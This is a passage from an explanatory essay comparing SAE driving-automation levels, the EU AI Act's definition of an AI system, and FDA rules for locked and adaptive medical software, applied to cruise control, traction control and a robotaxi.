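|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, if it acts at all | The driver | Stability control |
| 1 | Continuously controls either steering or speed | The driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Continuously controls both | The driver | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring |
| 3 | Performs the whole task under set conditions | The system watches the road, and a person takes over on request | A feature for motorway traffic jams |
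| 4 | Performs the whole task under set conditions | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop | A driverless taxi in one city |
| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a skilled person could drive | The system | A car that can drive itself on any ordinary road |

Conventional cruise control belongs at Level 0, "No Driving Automation", though some guides put it at Level 1. It can control the car's speed for hours, but that is not "sustained" operation as the standard defines it. A sustained system has to keep working both between and across external events, which are situations that call for a response, such as another vehicle or a traffic sign. According to a note to that definition, conventional cruise control does not respond to external events.

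Adaptive cruise control does respond to slower vehicles ahead, which puts it at Level 1, although its rule is just as fixed.

Stability control, anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency braking are also at Level 0, because they intervene only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Traction control belongs with them by the same reasoning. It monitors the wheels throughout the journey, just as emergency braking monitors the road, but the relevant duration is how long the system acts.

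The criteria for the levels do not include learning. A self-tuning cruise control that has estimated the weight of a caravan stays at Level 0. A robotaxi with a frozen policy that operates only in a limited area is at Level 4, and would stay there if it retrained itself every night. A high level also does not imply advanced technology. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

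Systems at Levels 3 to 5 have to monitor their own driving. In one of the standard's examples, a faulty brake pulls a Level 4 car to the left. The system recognizes the deviation, corrects the car's position and continues in a restricted mode until it can stop safely. At Level 2, the driver would have to notice the fault. The Level 4 system's monitoring is a form of self-assessment, but the system responds by stopping the car, and nothing requires it to improve its later driving.

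The tests that Orseau and Kenton proposed rely on observing a system or changing its surroundings. No such test can establish an SAE level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 car would still be Level 5 if it met one road it could not handle.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to anything from a single feature to full automation. Another reason is that a car may rely on outside help, as when a remote assistant gives a driverless taxi a path around roadworks. SAE also notes that autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and follow their users' commands. Smithers objected to the word on similar grounds.

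The main danger the levels address is confusion about who has to watch the road, so PAVE's chart includes a row on what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Someone who mistakes a Level 2 car for a Level 4 one may stop watching, even though they still have to notice what the system misses. But the standard imposes no requirements, and a high level doesn't guarantee safety.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

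The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, which took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply that definition. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), as of April the Commission had approved the guidelines but not formally adopted them. The final guidelines are dated 29 July and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

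Under the definition, an AI system runs on machines, operates with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It also infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

Autonomy is a necessary condition, but it is easy to meet because it means only some independence from human involvement while the system is working. A program that waits for someone to type in data and then produces a recommendation by itself is autonomous enough. Cruise control would probably qualify too, since it computes each throttle command without the driver. Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy is much more demanding because it concerns independence from the designer's prior knowledge.

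Adaptiveness means the system can learn in use, so the same input can later produce a different output. The European Commission reads the word "may" to mean that this ability is optional, so a neural network that never changes after it leaves the factory can be an AI system.

That leaves inference as the main test. Under the guidelines, whether a system infers depends mainly on how developers built it. A cruise control infers a throttle opening from a speed in a loose sense, but to qualify, its rule would have to come from techniques such as machine learning, which derives a model from data, or from logical reasoning over knowledge that experts have encoded. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

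Ordinary cruise control and traction control should therefore fall outside the definition, because they follow rules that engineers wrote. A robotaxi with a learned policy meets it, and the guidelines use self-driving cars as an example of AI that makes predictions and decisions in a very complex environment.

Systems that reason from human-written rules are harder to classify. Early medical expert systems count as AI, although people supplied all their knowledge. By the same reasoning, so would the underwater robot that works out from an ontology how to travel with a broken thruster. But the guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a formula people wrote, even though they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), a commentary by lawyers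 on the draft, complained that the examples seemed to lack an underlying logic and magnified a contradiction already present in recital 12. The chess program supports this criticism, because it finds moves nobody wrote down, much as an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, so that ability doesn't explain why the guidelines treat the two differently.

The self-tuning cruise control, which computes its gains from an estimate of the car's mass, is another doubtful case. The European Commission excludes some systems that estimate parameters for established physical models, and treats long use of a method as a sign that it is only "basic data processing". Both points suggest that the controller is not an AI system. However, the exclusion concerns adjustments that improve computing performance, not those that change how the system makes decisions, and the controller's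 new gains change how the car accelerates. A court could decide either way, though exclusion seems more likely. If the controller is excluded, the law would cover a network that will never change again but not a controller that adjusts itself on every journey.

This makes more sense given the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging the use of AI. Engineers can usually tell what a rule will do by reading it, but nobody has written down how a system with millions of trained weights will treat a particular person or an unusual object on the road. The difficulty of predicting its behaviour is the same whether or not the weights later change.

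According to the European Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act, because its obligations depend on the risk a system poses. Systems outside the definition can still cause harm, as the warnings about cruise control on ice show.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

A locked algorithm, like a frozen policy, stays the same after its manufacturer releases it, while an adaptive algorithm keeps learning in use. The distinction matters in medicine because the US Food and Drug Administration has to authorize many devices before anyone can sell them. An adaptive device might perform well during review and then change into something the reviewers never examined.

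When the agency completed its guidance on this subject in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked. Locking a device prevents unreviewed changes, but also prevents improvement. A program that reads X-rays may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, and correcting it normally requires a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

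A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. The idea comes from a 2019 discussion paper, and a December 2022 law gave it a statutory basis. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and checking them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition sets out the same elements in more detail.

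Suppose a program examines photographs of moles and finds 90 per cent of melanomas. Its manufacturer expects clinics to buy new cameras, so the plan describes retraining the program on photographs from them. The protocol requires each new version to find at least 90 per cent of the melanomas in a separate set of photographs, taken at clinics that supplied none of the training data. The plan also assesses the risk that a new version will do better with the new cameras but worse with the old ones. A version that meets the whole protocol can go into use without another submission. The manufacturer could not use this plan to add the diagnosis of rashes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

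In February 2020, for example, American regulators authorized Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorization included a plan for future modifications to the software.

The FDA's guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". An acceptance test gives less protection when changes are automatic. Suppose a version of the mole program really finds only 88 per cent of melanomas. On a test set of 400 melanomas, it has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 90 per cent or more. A manufacturer that retrains the program once a year takes this risk once a year. If the software produced such a version every night, and each version's score varied independently, one would probably pass within a week. A larger test set or a stricter threshold would reduce the risk, but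 the manufacturer has to plan for it before the learning starts.

The law also guards against a series of products that each pass review despite being slightly worse than the last. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that regulators cleared, before any changes under the plan.

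An approved plan resembles the projection that control engineers use to keep an adaptive parameter within safe limits. The device may change, but people decide beforehand how much it may change and what counts as an improvement. A device that could rewrite its own acceptance test would defeat the plan's purpose. Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring of their self-rewriting agents fixed for much the same reason.

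### The four systems compared

The table applies each criterion to cruise control, ordinary traction control, a robotaxi with a frozen policy, and the traction control that learned how to free a stuck car. This last system keeps updating its stored values in the customer's car. None of the four is a medical device, so the last column applies the medical distinction by analogy.

| System | SAE level | AI system under the EU definition? | Locked or adaptive? |
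|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0 | Probably not | Locked |
| Traction control | 0 | Probably not | Locked |
| Robotaxi with a frozen policy | 4 | Yes | Locked |
| Traction control that learns in use | 0 | Probably | Adaptive |

Each column groups the systems differently. Only the robotaxi performs the driving task. The robotaxi and the learning traction control both got their rules from training, but only the learning traction control changes its rule after sale.

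The program's status under EU law is less certain than the robotaxi's. The European Commission lists reinforcement learning as an AI technique, but excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The program learns only four numbers, so its manufacturer might argue that it is excluded. That argument would be much weaker for a version that used a neural network to interpret camera images.

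A small design change can alter a system's classification in one column without changing the others. Replacing the ordinary traction control's formula with a trained, frozen network would probably bring it under the EU definition, but the system would remain locked and at Level 0. If the robotaxi began to learn during its journeys, only the last column would change. A passenger can therefore conclude from "Level 4" that nobody in the car needs to watch the road, but not that the car will behave the same way next month.

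Medical change control plans address that second concern, but they do not apply to cars. Waymo's safety review before each robotaxi software release serves a similar purpose. Waymo says it sets its own acceptance criteria, whereas a medical device manufacturer must submit its criteria to a regulator before relying on them.
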